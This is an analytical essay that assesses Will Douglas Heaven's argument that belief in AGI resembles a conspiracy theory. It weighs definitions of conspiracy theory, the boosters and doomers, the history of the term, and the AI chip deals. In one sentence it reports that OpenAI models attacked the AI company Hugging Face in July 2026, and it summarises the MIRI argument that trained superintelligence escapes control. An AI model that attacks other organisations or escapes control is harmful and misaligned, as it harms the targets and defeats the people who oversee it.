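# Will Douglas Heaven's essay on AGI as a conspiracy theory

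## What the essay argues and whom it is about

*How AGI became the most consequential conspiracy theory of our time* is an essay by Will Douglas Heaven, published by MIT Technology Review on 30 October 2025. Heaven argues that belief in artificial general intelligence (AGI), a hypothetical AI with roughly the mental range of a person, works much like belief in a conspiracy theory, and that the people building AI gain most from it. The essay is part of "The New Conspiracy Age", a series about how the current boom in conspiracy theories is affecting science and technology. Heaven is the magazine's senior editor for AI and has a PhD in computer science from Imperial College London, according to Metacast's *AGI Is a Conspiracy Theory* (2025), the listing for a podcast interview about the essay. Much of the material comes from Heaven's interviews, including several with people who are sure that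 AGI is coming.

### What AGI means

AGI has no agreed definition. Heaven writes that most versions center on a machine that can match humans on a wide range of cognitive tasks, and that superintelligence would outdo humans on them. This doesn't specify which humans or which tasks. Christopher Symons, chief AI scientist at the health-care startup Lirio, told Heaven that "human-level intelligence" could mean an infinite number of things, since everybody's level is a bit different. When researchers at Google DeepMind sorted the existing definitions in 2023, they found that some people wanted the machine to learn, some wanted it to make money, and some wanted it to have a body and move about in the world.

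OpenAI's charter defines AGI as "highly autonomous systems that outperform humans at most economically ...". Tech Policy Press' *The Myth of AGI* quotes that line next to a leaked agreement in which OpenAI and Microsoft chose a test that is much easier to check, whether the system could generate $100 billion in profit. A system that excelled at a few lucrative jobs might pass the profit test while remaining far from matching people across all kinds of work.

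A second source of confusion is that "believing in AGI" can mean at least three things: that AGI is possible, that it is near (within a few years, say), or that it will either save humanity or destroy it. People hold these beliefs in different combinations. Ben Goertzel, the AI researcher who put the term on the cover of a book, has promoted the idea for decades but doubts that large language models, the text-producing systems behind ChatGPT, are the way to achieve it.

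Heaven often slides from one of these claims to another. The essay opens with the claims that AGI is two years off, or five, or maybe one, and that it will change everything. By the middle, the question is whether AGI is possible at all, and a smarter-than-human machine that can do it all has become "a dream, unmoored from reality". Shannon Vallor, who studies the ethics of technology at the University of Edinburgh, combines the claims when she says there is no real evidence for the idea that AGI is coming, that it is around the corner and that it is inevitable. But evidence against one claim may not count against another. A missed deadline should embarrass whoever named the date, for example, but it hardly weakens the claim that AGI can be built.

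### The argument

Heaven begins by comparing AGI's rise to that of a conspiracy theory. Such theories typically start on the fringe, and a few spread until they influence people in power. UFOs now come up in government hearings, and vaccine skepticism can become official policy. In his account, most serious researchers found AGI a bit of a joke in 2007, but by 2025 a company founded to build it was the most valuable private company in the world. This argument is pretty weak on its own, because ideas that turn out to be right also start on the fringe. Goertzel made more or less that reply to Heaven, pointing to the pundits who once explained why human flight and electrical power would never happen.

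Heaven's argument rests mostly on a list of what a conspiracy theory needs: a scheme flexible enough to keep people believing when things don't go to plan, the promise of a better future that believers can reach only by uncovering hidden truths, and a hope of salvation from the horrors of this world. Heaven concludes that AGI "just about checks all those boxes."

The flexibility comes partly from the vague definitions, which leave critics with nothing fixed to refute, and partly from the dates, which believers push back when a forecast fails or a new model disappoints. Jeremy Cohen, who studies conspiracy thinking in technology circles at McMaster University in Canada, supplied Heaven with an extreme case for comparison. Cohen once did research on People Unlimited, a community in Arizona whose members believed that they were immortal. When members died, including two of the founders, the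 others concluded that the dead must have done something wrong. Heaven sees a milder form of the same habit among AGI believers, who pick out the evidence that suits them and pass over the rest. (Heaven also allows, in the same breath, that the believers may be right.)

Heaven relies a good deal on personal experience to argue that talk of AGI appeals to a hidden truth. Researchers and engineers who mention AGI as a given talk as if they know something Heaven doesn't, but none has ever been able to say what it is. Cohen considers the revealing of a hidden truth fundamental to conspiracy thinking and hears it in the way people talk about AGI. David Krueger, a researcher at the University of Montreal who thinks AGI may be five years away, scoffed when Heaven suggested that AGI was an article of faith. Krueger thinks the article of faith is that AGI *won't* happen, and that the skeptics are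 denying the obvious. Heaven notes that Krueger also hedges, since no one knows for sure, but doesn't answer the point.

In the salvation story Heaven has in mind, AI gradually improves until it can build better AI by itself. That AI builds something better still, and the process speeds up until AGI arrives more or less all at once. Enthusiasts call this an intelligence explosion, and they call the point of no return the Singularity, a term the science fiction writer Vernor Vinge introduced in the 1980s. Cohen compares the mood to the New Age movement of the 1970s and '80s, whose followers expected humanity to enter an era of peace and expanded consciousness. Vallor thinks the New Agers at least trusted people to change the world, whereas AGI believers trust only technology. Vallor also thinks the belief is flattering, because anyone who helps to build AGI gets to feel like a midwife to machine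 gods.

Kelly Joyce, a sociologist at the University of North Carolina whom Heaven interviewed, sees the wild predictions as part of a long pattern of overpromising by the tech industry, and thinks it works every time because people already have a near-religious faith in technology. If Joyce is right, ordinary hype accounts for much of what Heaven describes, and the comparison with conspiracy theories explains less of it.

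Heaven argues that belief in AGI does damage by drawing money and attention away from practical uses of AI and into data centers and power plants on an enormous scale. He says it also gives people an excuse to neglect problems that need international cooperation and expensive aid, because they expect a machine to solve them soon. Tina Law, who studies technology policy at the University of California, Davis, worries that lobbyists are talking to policymakers about how AI will one day kill everyone, while inequality and other present-day effects get sidelined. She adds that when companies present something as inevitable, people start to doubt that they can resist it. Milton Mueller of the Georgia Institute of Technology fears the effect on foreign policy if governments come to see AGI as a new atomic bomb that gives its first owner power over everyone else.

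Several of these complaints are reasonable whatever one thinks about AGI. Krueger, who expects AGI soon, agrees that the industry's pursuit of it leads to neglect of things like better health care. But other complaints describe damage only if the believers are wrong, or at least expect AGI too soon. If AGI were five years away and dangerous, it would be sensible to spend time talking to policymakers about extinction.

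Late in the essay, Heaven introduces what he calls a late-game twist. Conspiracy theories normally feature a powerful group pulling strings in secret, but AGI believers don't accuse anyone of hiding AGI or holding it back. Heaven suggests that the puppet masters may be the people who have pushed AGI hardest, which would make some of the believers he compared to conspiracy theorists the conspirators as well. He writes that the leaders of Silicon Valley gain more from the myth than anybody else. An unnamed senior executive at an AI company says AGI always has to be six months to a year away, because with a longer wait the companies couldn't recruit from Jane Street, a trading firm that competes for the same mathematical talent.

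Near the end, Heaven also argues that intelligence is not a commodity that you can increase by adding data or computing power. He says smart people are brilliant at one thing and hopeless at another, and some Nobel Prize winners are really bad at the piano. This is an objection to the possibility of AGI, or at least to the usual reasons for expecting it, and it doesn't depend on the comparison with a conspiracy theory.

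The essay's argument is less literal than its title suggests. Heaven says that AGI is not a conspiracy, or "not exactly", and that calling it one "isn't a perfect analogy". Heaven also declines to use the parallel to dismiss the "very real, often jaw-dropping results" of people in the field, and gives the believers among them particular credit. Heaven presents even the twist as a "what if", and later calls the group behind it only a "maybe-cabal". Elsewhere, though, Heaven uses phrases like "the AGI conspiracy" without a qualifier. The essay is most fairly read as claiming a resemblance, which leaves the questions of how close the resemblance is and whether it tells us anything about AGI.

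### Boosters and doomers

The most prominent targets are three chief executives: Sam Altman of OpenAI, Dario Amodei of Anthropic and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind. Heaven quotes Amodei on AGI as a "country of geniuses", Hassabis on colonizing the galaxy, and Altman on abundance and on people having more children. He complains that the same men who promise utopia also present themselves as saving everyone from disaster. In 2023 all three signed a 22-word statement that "mitigating the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority", on a par with pandemics and nuclear war.

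The statement doesn't fit that charge well. The Center for AI Safety, the nonprofit that hosts it, announced it on 30 May 2023. The Center for AI Safety's *Statement on AI Risk* doesn't mention AGI or dates, so a person could sign it while thinking that AGI was fifty years off. The signatories also include more than people selling AI. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Extinction Statement Press Release* (2023) lists executives from Microsoft, OpenAI, Google and Anthropic alongside Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, the two most cited computer scientists, and professors who study pandemics, climate change and nuclear technology. It is also consistent to think that a very powerful technology could go very well or very badly. It does seem odd to believe in the bad outcome and keep building. Katja Grace, lead researcher at AI Impacts, which surveys AI researchers about their field, put this best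 when she told Heaven that tech CEOs warn of superintelligence killing everyone, "but they're laughing while they say it."

Heaven uses Ilya Sutskever, a cofounder of OpenAI and its former chief scientist, to illustrate something closer to religion. He reportedly led chants of "Feel the AGI!" at team meetings, and told Heaven that there would be "a before and an after". In 2024 he left to cofound Safe Superintelligence, a startup meant to stop AGI from going rogue. The essay also mentions Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI employee turned investor, who wrote the 165-page manifesto "Situational Awareness" in 2024. Heaven says that you needn't read it to get the idea, which is that you either see what's coming or you don't. This brief dismissal leaves out whatever reasons Aschenbrenner gives.

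Heaven is harshest on Eliezer Yudkowsky, cofounder of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), and Nate Soares, its president. MIRI is a nonprofit that works on the dangers of advanced AI. Heaven says their 2025 book, *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, makes "wild claims, with little evidence". They want an international ban that governments would enforce even at the risk of nuclear retaliation, a demand Heaven calls extreme.

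Their case rests on how companies make modern AI. Engineers grow these systems through training instead of designing them piece by piece, a distinction Lawfare treats as central to the book. Clearer Thinking's *Will AI superintelligence kill us all?* (2025), the notes to an interview with Soares, describes the worry that training produces "alien drives" that make a system hard to control. They conclude from this that whoever builds a superhuman AI will by default lose control of it, which AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025) presents as the core of the argument.

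This claim is about what happens *if* someone builds superintelligence with anything like present methods, so it could be true even if nobody manages that for a century. MIRI also thinks the goal may be close. *The Problem*, an introduction that MIRI staff wrote separately from the book, says that recent progress seems to have brought AI that can do anything a human can "within reach". That is a further claim that needs its own evidence.

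People in the field use "boosters" for those who expect AGI to bring abundance and "doomers" for those who expect catastrophe. Heaven treats them as one group of believers, caught up in a fever dream that is "techno-utopian (or techno-dystopian—pick your pill)". He is partly right, because both camps expect a single event that splits history in two, and they share a good deal of history themselves. Altman has credited Yudkowsky with getting many people at OpenAI interested in AGI. But the camps disagree sharply about what to do. Altman is raising money to build AGI, while Yudkowsky and Soares want governments to forbid it, and Krueger, another doomer in the essay, says that "we should stop immediately". Heaven ends up with an explanation based on profit, which works much better for Altman than for the doomers.

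### How the essay travelled

On 7 November 2025, a week after publication, Heaven was the guest on QAA, a podcast formerly called QAnon Anonymous. According to Metacast, the hosts asked about the conspiracy-like talk in the AI industry, whether AGI is just "vibes and snake oil", and how to tell a technical breakthrough from Silicon Valley hyperbole. They called the episode "AGI Is a Conspiracy Theory", without the qualifier "not exactly".

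Other outlets also stated the claim more bluntly. Guillaud (2025), in *Intelligence artificielle générale*, summarised the essay for French readers on 18 November under a headline calling AGI the tech industry's conspiracist delirium, although the text keeps Heaven's qualification that AGI meets *nearly* all the criteria. A week later, the Genetic Literacy Project published an excerpt as *The fear that AI machines will soon be smarter than humans* (2025), whose full headline dismisses that fear as "just another conspiracy theory". The headline leaves out AGI's boosters, though Heaven's essay gives them at least as much space as those who fear it. Mind Matters, a news site about natural and artificial intelligence, also ran a passage with approval, remarking that its regular readers would know better than to believe the hype. MIT Technology Review held a roundtable on conspiracies and, in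 January 2026, reissued the essay as an eBook for subscribers.

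## Whether belief in AGI fits the definition of a conspiracy theory

Benjamin Dow, who researches belief in conspiracy theories at Southern Methodist University, gives the usual definition in The Skeptic's *Don't let reasonable fear about AI's harms slip into another form of conspiracy theories* (2026). A conspiracy theory explains an event or a set of circumstances as the product of a secret plot by powerful actors with malevolent ends. Belief in AGI doesn't look much like this, because it is mostly a forecast of what engineers will manage to build and doesn't require anyone to be plotting. Heaven gets around this problem by using a different list of three ingredients (a flexible scheme, hidden truths and a hope of salvation), which leaves out the plot that most definitions start with.

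### Definitions from philosophy

Philosophers tend to prefer a looser definition. In *Of Conspiracy Theories*, Keeley (1999) defines a conspiracy theory as a proposed explanation of a historical event by the actions of a fairly small group working in secret. The conspirators needn't be all-powerful. They need secrecy because other people would get in their way if they acted openly. A theory can meet this definition and still be true, as the standard account of Watergate does.

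Keeley then lists five traits of the theories people usually mean when they use the term as an insult. Such theories contradict an official or obvious account, attribute nefarious intentions, connect seemingly unrelated events, and concern well-guarded secrets. They also rely on "errant data", stray facts that the official account contradicts or leaves unexplained. Belief in AGI fits this list poorly. Heaven himself calls it "the dominant narrative shaping an entire industry", which makes it close to the official account. Boosters think the AI companies are openly doing good, whereas Keeley knew of no popular conspiracy theory in which powerful people were secretly doing good. And believers mostly argue from the general trend of AI progress rather than from stray facts.

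The closest match is with Heaven's complaint that nobody can debunk AGI. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?*, a later survey that is much more critical of conspiracy theories than Keeley is, describes them as "self-sealing", meaning that believers reinterpret evidence against the theory as the work of the conspirators. But when OpenAI's GPT-5 disappointed people in 2025, the believers in Heaven's account moved back their predicted dates for AGI rather than claiming that someone had faked the disappointment.

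Keeley thinks the real fault of conspiracy theories is that the believer has to distrust more and more people as the evidence fails to turn up, not that the theories are unfalsifiable. A theory that starts with a few federal agents has to expand to include the FBI and then the press, until there is hardly anyone left to trust. Unfalsifiability is less of a problem for Keeley because missing evidence is what you'd expect if powerful people are hiding it, and investigators who insisted on falsifiability might have given up on Watergate too early. AGI believers don't need to distrust more and more people, but since nobody is hiding AGI from them, they also can't blame a cover-up for missing evidence. A believer who went on explaining away failures forever would therefore be in a worse position than someone investigating Nixon.

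Heaven could have used a different idea from the same literature. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Conspiracy Theories* summarizes the philosopher Steve Clarke's view that conspiracy theories are "degenerating research programs". Their defenders keep adjusting the side assumptions to protect the central claim, and the theory never correctly predicts anything new. Clarke's example is the theory that Elvis Presley's funeral was faked. The Watergate theory, by contrast, led journalists to predictions that came true. One could accuse AGI believers of running a degenerating program without mentioning conspiracies, and whether the accusation was fair would depend on their record of forecasts.

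Even a perfect match with the definition wouldn't show that the believers are wrong. Dow says conspiracy theories are not inherently false, and many philosophers are "particularists", who think each theory should be judged on its own evidence. Boudry, a philosopher at Ghent University, disagrees and defends a moderate suspicion of the whole class. But Boudry is talking about theories in which a group acts in secret for nefarious goals, so it isn't clear why that suspicion should apply to a belief that involves no such group.

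Heaven did say "not exactly", and he can fairly reply that he was comparing habits of mind. A reader on Hacker News, a forum popular with programmers, defended him in roughly this way on 4 November 2025. The mirror site frontpage preserves about the first two hours of that discussion. The recorded replies to Heaven come mainly from people he interviewed and from anonymous readers, whose arguments can be judged only on their merits.

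### Hidden truths

Heaven's main evidence for a hidden truth is that insiders seem to know something and can't tell him what it is. One Hacker News reader replied that insiders have told him several times and that he wasn't willing to listen. The reader's example was "Situational Awareness", the Aschenbrenner manifesto that Heaven says you needn't read. The reader said it contains detailed analyses of how researchers make AI systems more intelligent, by changing the training data, computing power or network design, and of why similar progress should continue. Lindsay (2025), in *AGI Eschatology and Security Scatology*, quotes the manifesto's predictions that AGI will bring "a decisive and overwhelming military advantage" and could even topple the US government.

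Aschenbrenner published both the technical argument and the military one, so anyone can check them, even if they find the first naive and the second lurid. Heaven says believers feel that they don't need "cold, hard facts", which is an odd description of Aschenbrenner's 165-page document. The believers also argue with each other in public. A month before Heaven's essay came out, Goertzel published "Why 'Everyone Dies' Gets AGI All Wrong", a response to Yudkowsky and Soares.

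A reader who liked the essay suggested that the truth needn't be hidden from everyone, but can be "elite knowledge" that sets the believers apart from "the sheeple". This suggestion has some merit. When Heaven asked Goertzel why people are skeptical, part of the answer was that "most people only believe what they see in front of their faces", which is a rather condescending response to critics. Chanting "Feel the AGI!" is also not an argument. But on this looser reading, anyone who thinks that most people have missed something important partly fits the definition of a conspiracy theorist, including Heaven, who promises to reveal AGI "for what it is".

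Heaven is also a bit unfair to Goertzel. Goertzel told him it was surprising that people with a deep technical understanding of large language models still think these models could become human-level AGI, then added that "you can't prove it's not true". Heaven responds to the last remark with "And there it is", as if a believer had just retreated to an untestable claim. But Goertzel is a skeptic on this question, and was admitting that the other side might be right.

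Krueger replied that the skeptics are the ones with an article of faith. This is about half right. Somebody who says AGI won't happen owes us a reason, just as much as somebody who says it is five years away. But Krueger's argument in the essay is that there is no obvious reason why AGI *won't* come. That supports the claim that AGI is possible, but not the claim that it is five years away.

### Salvation

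The parallel with salvation comes mostly from Jeremy Cohen, whom HOLO's *AGI Hype Mirrors Conspiracy Thinking, Experts Argue* (2025) identifies as an anthropologist of religion. Heaven writes that people in the New Age movement expected to transcend their limitations through practices like astrology and carefully choosing crystals. Cohen sees a similar expectation in the tech industry, which anticipates a "millenarian turn" into a techno-utopian future. Millenarian movements expect a sudden, total transformation of the world, usually soon.

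Shannon Vallor suggests that AGI appeals to many people because it is the one thing that still gives them hope. Technology once promised steady progress, but Vallor thinks "we've passed the peak of that", and other ways of improving people's lives seem exhausted too. At the extreme, AGI becomes a kind of god that can relieve earthly suffering.

All this describes a religious movement pretty well, but it's hard to see what it has to do with conspiracies. Heaven opens the essay by comparing AGI with the Second Coming, with the Heaven's Gate group awaiting its UFO, and with QAnon. Only QAnon is a conspiracy theory. QAnon promises a day of reckoning, which its followers call the storm, so hopes of salvation and theories about plots can go together. But it counts as a conspiracy theory because its followers believe that a secret cabal of senior Democrats and Hollywood stars abuses children, and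 without that belief it would just be a prophecy. One Hacker News reader thought that Heaven made many good observations but disliked the way he blurred religious and doomsday thinking with conspiracy thinking, and pointed out that "there's nobody conspiring on the other side of AGI."

Other critics of AGI make their case without appealing to conspiracy. Lindsay, a professor at Georgia Tech who puts the chances of AGI appearing in 2027, 2030 or 2041 at about zero, calls the talk eschatology, a doctrine of the end times. In Lindsay's account, the boosters await an "automated messiah" and the doomers look to regulation to hold off the end. Lindsay also accuses the promoters of bullshit in the philosopher Harry Frankfurt's sense, which is speech meant to persuade without any interest in truth. In *On the Miraculous Tradition in Silicon Valley Thought*, Karpf is suspicious of AGI mainly because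 it is so convenient, a miracle due to arrive just when American politics seems beyond repair.

Psychology could lend Heaven's argument some support. Dow says that people adopt conspiracy theories to make sense of uncertainty, to feel secure and in control, and to belong, and that AI stirs up all three needs. Belief in AGI may well satisfy them. But Dow also calls these needs universal, and churches and football clubs satisfy them too, so satisfying them is not enough to make a belief a conspiracy theory.

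The doomers fit the salvation story worst of all. According to MIT Technology Review, Yudkowsky has put the chance that AGI would be a catastrophe at 99.5%, so he isn't hoping for it to save anyone. A religion of the end times can include people who expect catastrophe, which is another reason to prefer that comparison.

### Whether AGI is a fantasy

Another Hacker News reader complained that Heaven had assumed what he needed to show. If you assume that AGI is fake and impossible, belief in it will look like a conspiracy theory. Heaven quotes Alan Turing, who said in 1951 that thinking machines would probably soon "outstrip our feeble powers", and then calls the idea a myth, and the reader wanted to know why Turing was wrong.

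Heaven's defender called this a straw man, because Heaven claimed only that AI boosterism has the hallmarks of conspiratorial thinking. That is a good defense of the list of ingredients, since people could meet all of them and still be right. But it doesn't justify Heaven's use of "myth", "fantasy" and "fairy tales", which all imply that AGI isn't coming.

Heaven's one argument for that is that intelligence isn't a quantity you can ratchet up. The reader who had defended "Situational Awareness" replied that AI researchers routinely do just that. Heaven is right that people's abilities are uneven, but the fact that few people are both physicists and pianists doesn't mean that no machine could be both. Another skeptical reader raised a more technical doubt, that language models can only ever know what existing language can express. Somebody answered that engineers can also turn images, sounds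 and pressure readings into tokens, the units these models process.

Heaven also emphasizes how strange the believers sound. But one reader pointed out that someone who talked in 1900 about moon landings and extinction from atomic weapons would have sounded unhinged too. Goertzel makes the same point by comparing AGI with human flight and electrical power. Both arguments are limited by the fact that pundits have also been right to doubt plenty of machines that never worked.

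The best answer to the moon example came from a reader who accepted it, but imagined somebody in 1900 raising funds for a moon landing and claiming that success was imminent, with no evidence of having solved the technical problems. People would have considered this a fraud, and the 1969 landings wouldn't change that. This is a fair criticism of any chief executive who names a date for AGI without being able to defend it, but it has no bearing on whether AGI is possible.

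Heaven spends much of the essay on where the idea of AGI came from and who profits from it. These are relevant, but neither settles whether the idea is true. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy, philosophers who assess conspiracy theories look at the motives of the people proposing them. Keeley points out that most of us have never tested whether gold is an element, and believe it because we trust the people who did. Most of us can't see inside an AI company either, so we have to decide whom to trust. A large financial stake is a good reason to discount what Altman says, but a much weaker reason to discount Krueger, who wants the companies to stop, and no reason to ignore an argument you can check yourself.

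### The closing twist

Heaven identifies no plotters until late in his essay, when he presents the people who run the AI companies as "shadowy puppet masters". But Altman, Amodei and Hassabis announce what they want to build and raise money for it in public, whereas the conspirators Keeley describes hide because other people would otherwise stop them. People can do a lot of harm by openly profiting from a belief, especially one they hold themselves, but that isn't a secret plot.

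A plot would require something like the leaders privately disbelieving in AGI and agreeing to keep the story going. Heaven would then be offering a conspiracy theory of his own, and it would fit Dow's definition much better than belief in AGI does. It might even be true, as the Watergate theory was, but the essay contains little evidence for it. The unnamed executive who said that AGI always needs to be six months to a year away revealed a motive, and perhaps some cynicism, but no agreement between companies. The leaked contract that defined AGI by profit was confidential, but it doesn't show that OpenAI or Microsoft thought AGI was a myth. In Heaven's portrait, Sutskever seems sincerely frightened of the technology he spent his career making possible, which counts against a plot. Keeley would add that large organizations are bad at keeping explosive secrets because they contain too many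 people with their own agendas.

Perhaps Heaven means the twist mostly as a joke about the genre, since he presents it as a "what if". That joke is slightly risky. *What Is a Conspiracy Theory?* discusses the work of the political scientists Russell Muirhead and Nancy Rosenblum, who have identified a newer conspiracism that drops the theory and the evidence and relies on innuendo. Heaven's essay as a whole is nothing like that, because it is full of named people and reporting, but the passage about puppet masters comes close. The reader who had defended Heaven on Hacker News gave a simpler explanation that fits the same facts without requiring a conspiracy: the potential to make money "supercharges" the whole thing and lifts it out of niche communities.

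### Later uses of the label

The Genetic Literacy Project had already used Heaven's comparison to dismiss fears about AI. On 14 September 2026 Donald Trump went further, although there is no sign that he got the idea from Heaven. ABC News' *Trump calls AI risks a 'hoax,' says there is a 'SICK conspiracy'* (2026) quotes his posts calling the idea of AI taking over the world "a HOAX". Trump also wrote that "there is a SICK conspiracy going on against AI and Data Centers", and that only China was happy about it. Two days earlier, Amodei had published an essay calling for slower development of AI, partly because OpenAI models had attacked the AI company Hugging Face in July. Altman had supported Amodei.

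Basu (2026) reports in *I am the Hoax Buster* that Trump put the warnings in the same category as the Russia investigation, climate change and his own impeachments. David Sacks, his AI adviser, had similarly blamed a well-funded "Doomer Industrial Complex" that includes former Biden officials. Sacks and his podcast co-hosts had also suggested that the latest alarm was a coordinated "psyop" tied to the election season.

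These claims fit the definition far better than belief in AGI does, because they involve a hidden group with harmful aims. Dow uses Trump's posts as an example of conspiratorial rhetoric and notes that Trump offered no evidence of the plot. Critics of the AI companies can make the same mistake. Dow thinks it is reasonable to suspect the companies of withholding information or serving themselves. But Dow thinks some people go much too far in believing that the companies are developing AI to eliminate jobs so that citizens will depend on a universal basic income.

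Trump and Heaven also disagree completely about motives. Heaven thinks the AGI story, including its predictions of doom, makes money for the companies, and Lindsay adds that safety rules would conveniently make it harder for upstarts to compete. Trump asked when the leaders of an industry had ever called for regulation that would drive them "into oblivion and bankruptcy".

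## What the interviews, the history and the money show

Heaven's case that the AGI story enriches its promoters depends heavily on what people told him. The essay is a reported feature, and its evidence consists of interviews with people Heaven chose, a short history of the term "AGI" and two very large business deals.

### The people Heaven interviewed

Ten people supply most of the testimony. Four have worked on AI: Goertzel, Krueger, Symons and Shane Legg, who worked for Goertzel before cofounding DeepMind. Grace surveys AI researchers. The other five (Vallor, Cohen, Joyce, Law and Mueller) study the ethics, culture or politics of technology.

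Of the ten, only Krueger gives a date for AGI, and Heaven spends just a few lines on the reasons for it. Some of Legg's remarks were about five years old when the essay came out. Altman, Amodei and Hassabis appear only through their public statements, so nobody running a leading AI company answers the essay's charge.

The interviews are good evidence of how the term spread, which Goertzel and Legg saw at first hand, and of what the talk about AGI resembles, which Cohen is well placed to judge. But ten conversations can't show how common a belief is among AI researchers, and a sociologist has no special knowledge of whether AGI is near. Grace's survey results could have helped show how common the belief is, but Heaven leaves them out and quotes her on the laughing CEOs instead.

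Survey data might have strengthened the essay. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the tech industry, cites a poll of nearly 500 AI researchers in which 76 percent thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. The answers date from early 2025 and concern only one route to AGI, but they are better evidence of opinion in the field than a handful of quotations.

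### How the term spread

In the late 1990s Goertzel ran a startup called Webmind, which tried to train a kind of digital baby brain on the early internet and soon went bust. When he later wanted a book title that would set his ambitions apart from ordinary AI, Legg suggested "Artificial General Intelligence". The book came out in 2007. Legg told Heaven that he had no especially clear definition in mind, so the term was vague well before any company could profit from its vagueness. He was thinking of AGI as a field of study, not as something to be built.

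Accounts differ on the origin of the term "AGI". *Deep Hype in Artificial General Intelligence* (Belsunces Gonçalves, 2025) credits Goertzel and Cassio Pennachin with coining it in 2007. The AI Now Institute dates it to 1997, when it was used in contrast to expert systems, programs that applied fixed rules within a narrow specialty. Heaven says only that the term became popular less than 20 years ago, which is consistent with both accounts.

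Goertzel thinks a few things took the idea mainstream. From 2008 he helped run an annual AGI conference, often alongside the big academic meetings, and it drew more students each year. Legg took the term to DeepMind, which he founded with Hassabis and Mustafa Suleyman in 2010, when talk of AGI still got "an astonishing amount of eye-rolling at conferences". The early believers also knew some very rich people, including the investor Peter Thiel. Goertzel did some work for Thiel's hedge fund and remembers spending a day at the Four Seasons in San Francisco trying to drum AGI into Thiel's head. Thiel was also hearing from Yudkowsky that AGI would kill everybody.

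According to MIT Technology Review, Yudkowsky then introduced Thiel to DeepMind's founders, and Thiel became one of the company's first big investors. In 2014 the philosopher Nick Bostrom published *Superintelligence*, which put Yudkowsky's ideas in a form that people like Bill Gates and Elon Musk would read. A year later Musk and Thiel helped set up OpenAI. Arc confirms some of these ties, reporting that Thiel helped pay for Yudkowsky's institute and that Legg first took superintelligence seriously after hearing Yudkowsky give a talk.

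Heaven is right that a small circle of acquaintances did a lot to make AGI respectable. But ideas can also become respectable because of new evidence. Most geologists dismissed Alfred Wegener's theory of continental drift for about half a century, then came round when studies of the sea floor supported it. The essay contains some evidence that AGI gained support in this way too, which is awkward for Heaven's argument. In 2023 Microsoft researchers who had tried an early version of OpenAI's GPT-4 published a paper called "Sparks of Artificial General Intelligence". Goertzel says that the technology was working better than researchers had expected, and that AGI "genuinely started to seem more plausible" as a result. He doesn't think GPT-4 contained any such sparks, but researchers who change their minds because of a surprising result are still doing something quite different from the immortals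 of Arizona.

The older history also conflicts with a story that starts on the fringe. In 1955 John McCarthy and his colleagues asked the US government for money to study what they called "artificial intelligence". They proposed to make machines use language, form concepts, solve problems then reserved for humans and improve themselves. Heaven treats this application, along with Turing's broadcast, as the root of the myth. The application also shows that the people who named the field openly aimed for general intelligence. That aim later became embarrassing, and Goertzel helped revive it. Machines that use language are now common, so part of McCarthy's proposal was a reasonable research plan.

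A skeptic can reply that the ambition went beyond the evidence from the beginning. O'Sullivan's essay *The Politics Of Superintelligence*, published by the magazine Noema in December 2025, traces the idea of self-improving machines through the mathematicians John von Neumann and I. J. Good. O'Sullivan, who lectures in digital humanities at University College Cork, objects that their ideas were extrapolations, which people repeated until they sounded like prophecy.

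### What became of the chip deals

Heaven's main example of the resources "being sunk into this grand project" is a pair of deals OpenAI announced in autumn 2025. Nvidia, the dominant maker of AI chips, would invest up to $100 billion and supply at least 10 gigawatts of computing capacity. Its rival AMD would supply another six. These figures measure the electricity the equipment needs, and a large nuclear reactor produces about one gigawatt.

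Nvidia's $100 billion agreement with OpenAI was a letter of intent, not a completed investment, as Lichtenberg (2025) reported at the time in *Nvidia pours $100 billion into OpenAI*. That December, Fortune (2025) found that the companies still hadn't signed a final deal, and quoted Nvidia's warning to investors that there was "no assurance" of completing it. By February 2026, the companies had dropped the plan in favor of a $30 billion investment by Nvidia, according to eWeek's *Nvidia and OpenAI Rewrite a $100B Idea Into a $30B Bet* (2026).

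The spending plans soon grew again. On 17 August 2026 Nvidia agreed to guarantee up to $105 billion for a data center campus in Pike County, Ohio. A company backed by SoftBank will build the campus, and OpenAI will lease it for up to 20 years. Hong (2026), in *OpenAI data center deal with Nvidia comes in $145 billion lower*, reports that the site could reach eight gigawatts, with the first 800 megawatts due in 2028. Nvidia puts the total cost at $50 billion to $60 billion per gigawatt, so the full campus would cost at least $400 billion. The guarantee is much smaller, and Nvidia pays only if it is called on. Reports differ on what the guarantee covers. Hong says it includes some lease and power payments, but Dina (2026), in *Nvidia's $105bn Ohio guarantee covers buildings, not OpenAI*, says it protects the value of the data centers and not OpenAI's rent.

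AMD gave OpenAI and Meta warrants, which are rights to buy its shares, in exchange for huge chip orders. It recorded a $1.1 billion cost for the warrants in the third quarter of 2026, as deliveries began (Colliander, 2026, *AMD:s AI-avtal kostar över en miljard dollar*). If the two customers use all their warrants, they could own about a sixth of AMD. In November, the cloud company TensorWave agreed to supply OpenAI with 457 megawatts of AMD capacity over six years (Dina, 2026, *TensorWave OpenAI deal*), less than 8 percent of the six gigawatts originally announced.

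It is hard to say how much of this spending depends on belief in AGI. OpenAI gave two reasons for the Ohio campus: to meet "growing demand for advanced AI" and to keep its research lead "in pursuit of our mission", which is to build AGI that benefits everyone. The same chips can serve current customers and train future models, so the spending can't be cleanly divided between the two. Belsunces Gonçalves points out that OpenAI's funding round of April 2025, worth up to $40 billion, had AGI research as an explicit purpose. But Heaven mocks Altman for saying that without more data centers people would have to choose between a cure for cancer and free education, then announcing erotic chats for ChatGPT a few weeks later. That announcement is a good sign that OpenAI also wants to make money from ordinary products.

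The best test is whether enough money comes in from customers outside the industry. Hong describes the Ohio campus in those terms, because Nvidia increasingly helps to finance the buildings that create demand for its own chips. Critics call this circular financing, but Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, disputes the description. Much of the construction makes sense without AGI if outside customers pay enough for what AI can already do. If they don't, Heaven's picture of an industry paying for a dream will be much more convincing. Investors, at least, don't seem to accept the spending uncritically. When reports in July suggested that the guarantee might reach $250 billion, Nvidia's shares fell by about 4.5 percent during the day.

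### Whether AGI diverts money and attention

Christopher Symons, who works for a health-care AI startup, calls the pursuit of AGI "a huge missed opportunity". He thinks the money could go to problems we already know how to solve, and that companies with hundreds of billions of dollars don't need to choose a practical project. He knows from his work what such projects look like, but his part of the industry would also gain if investors took his advice.

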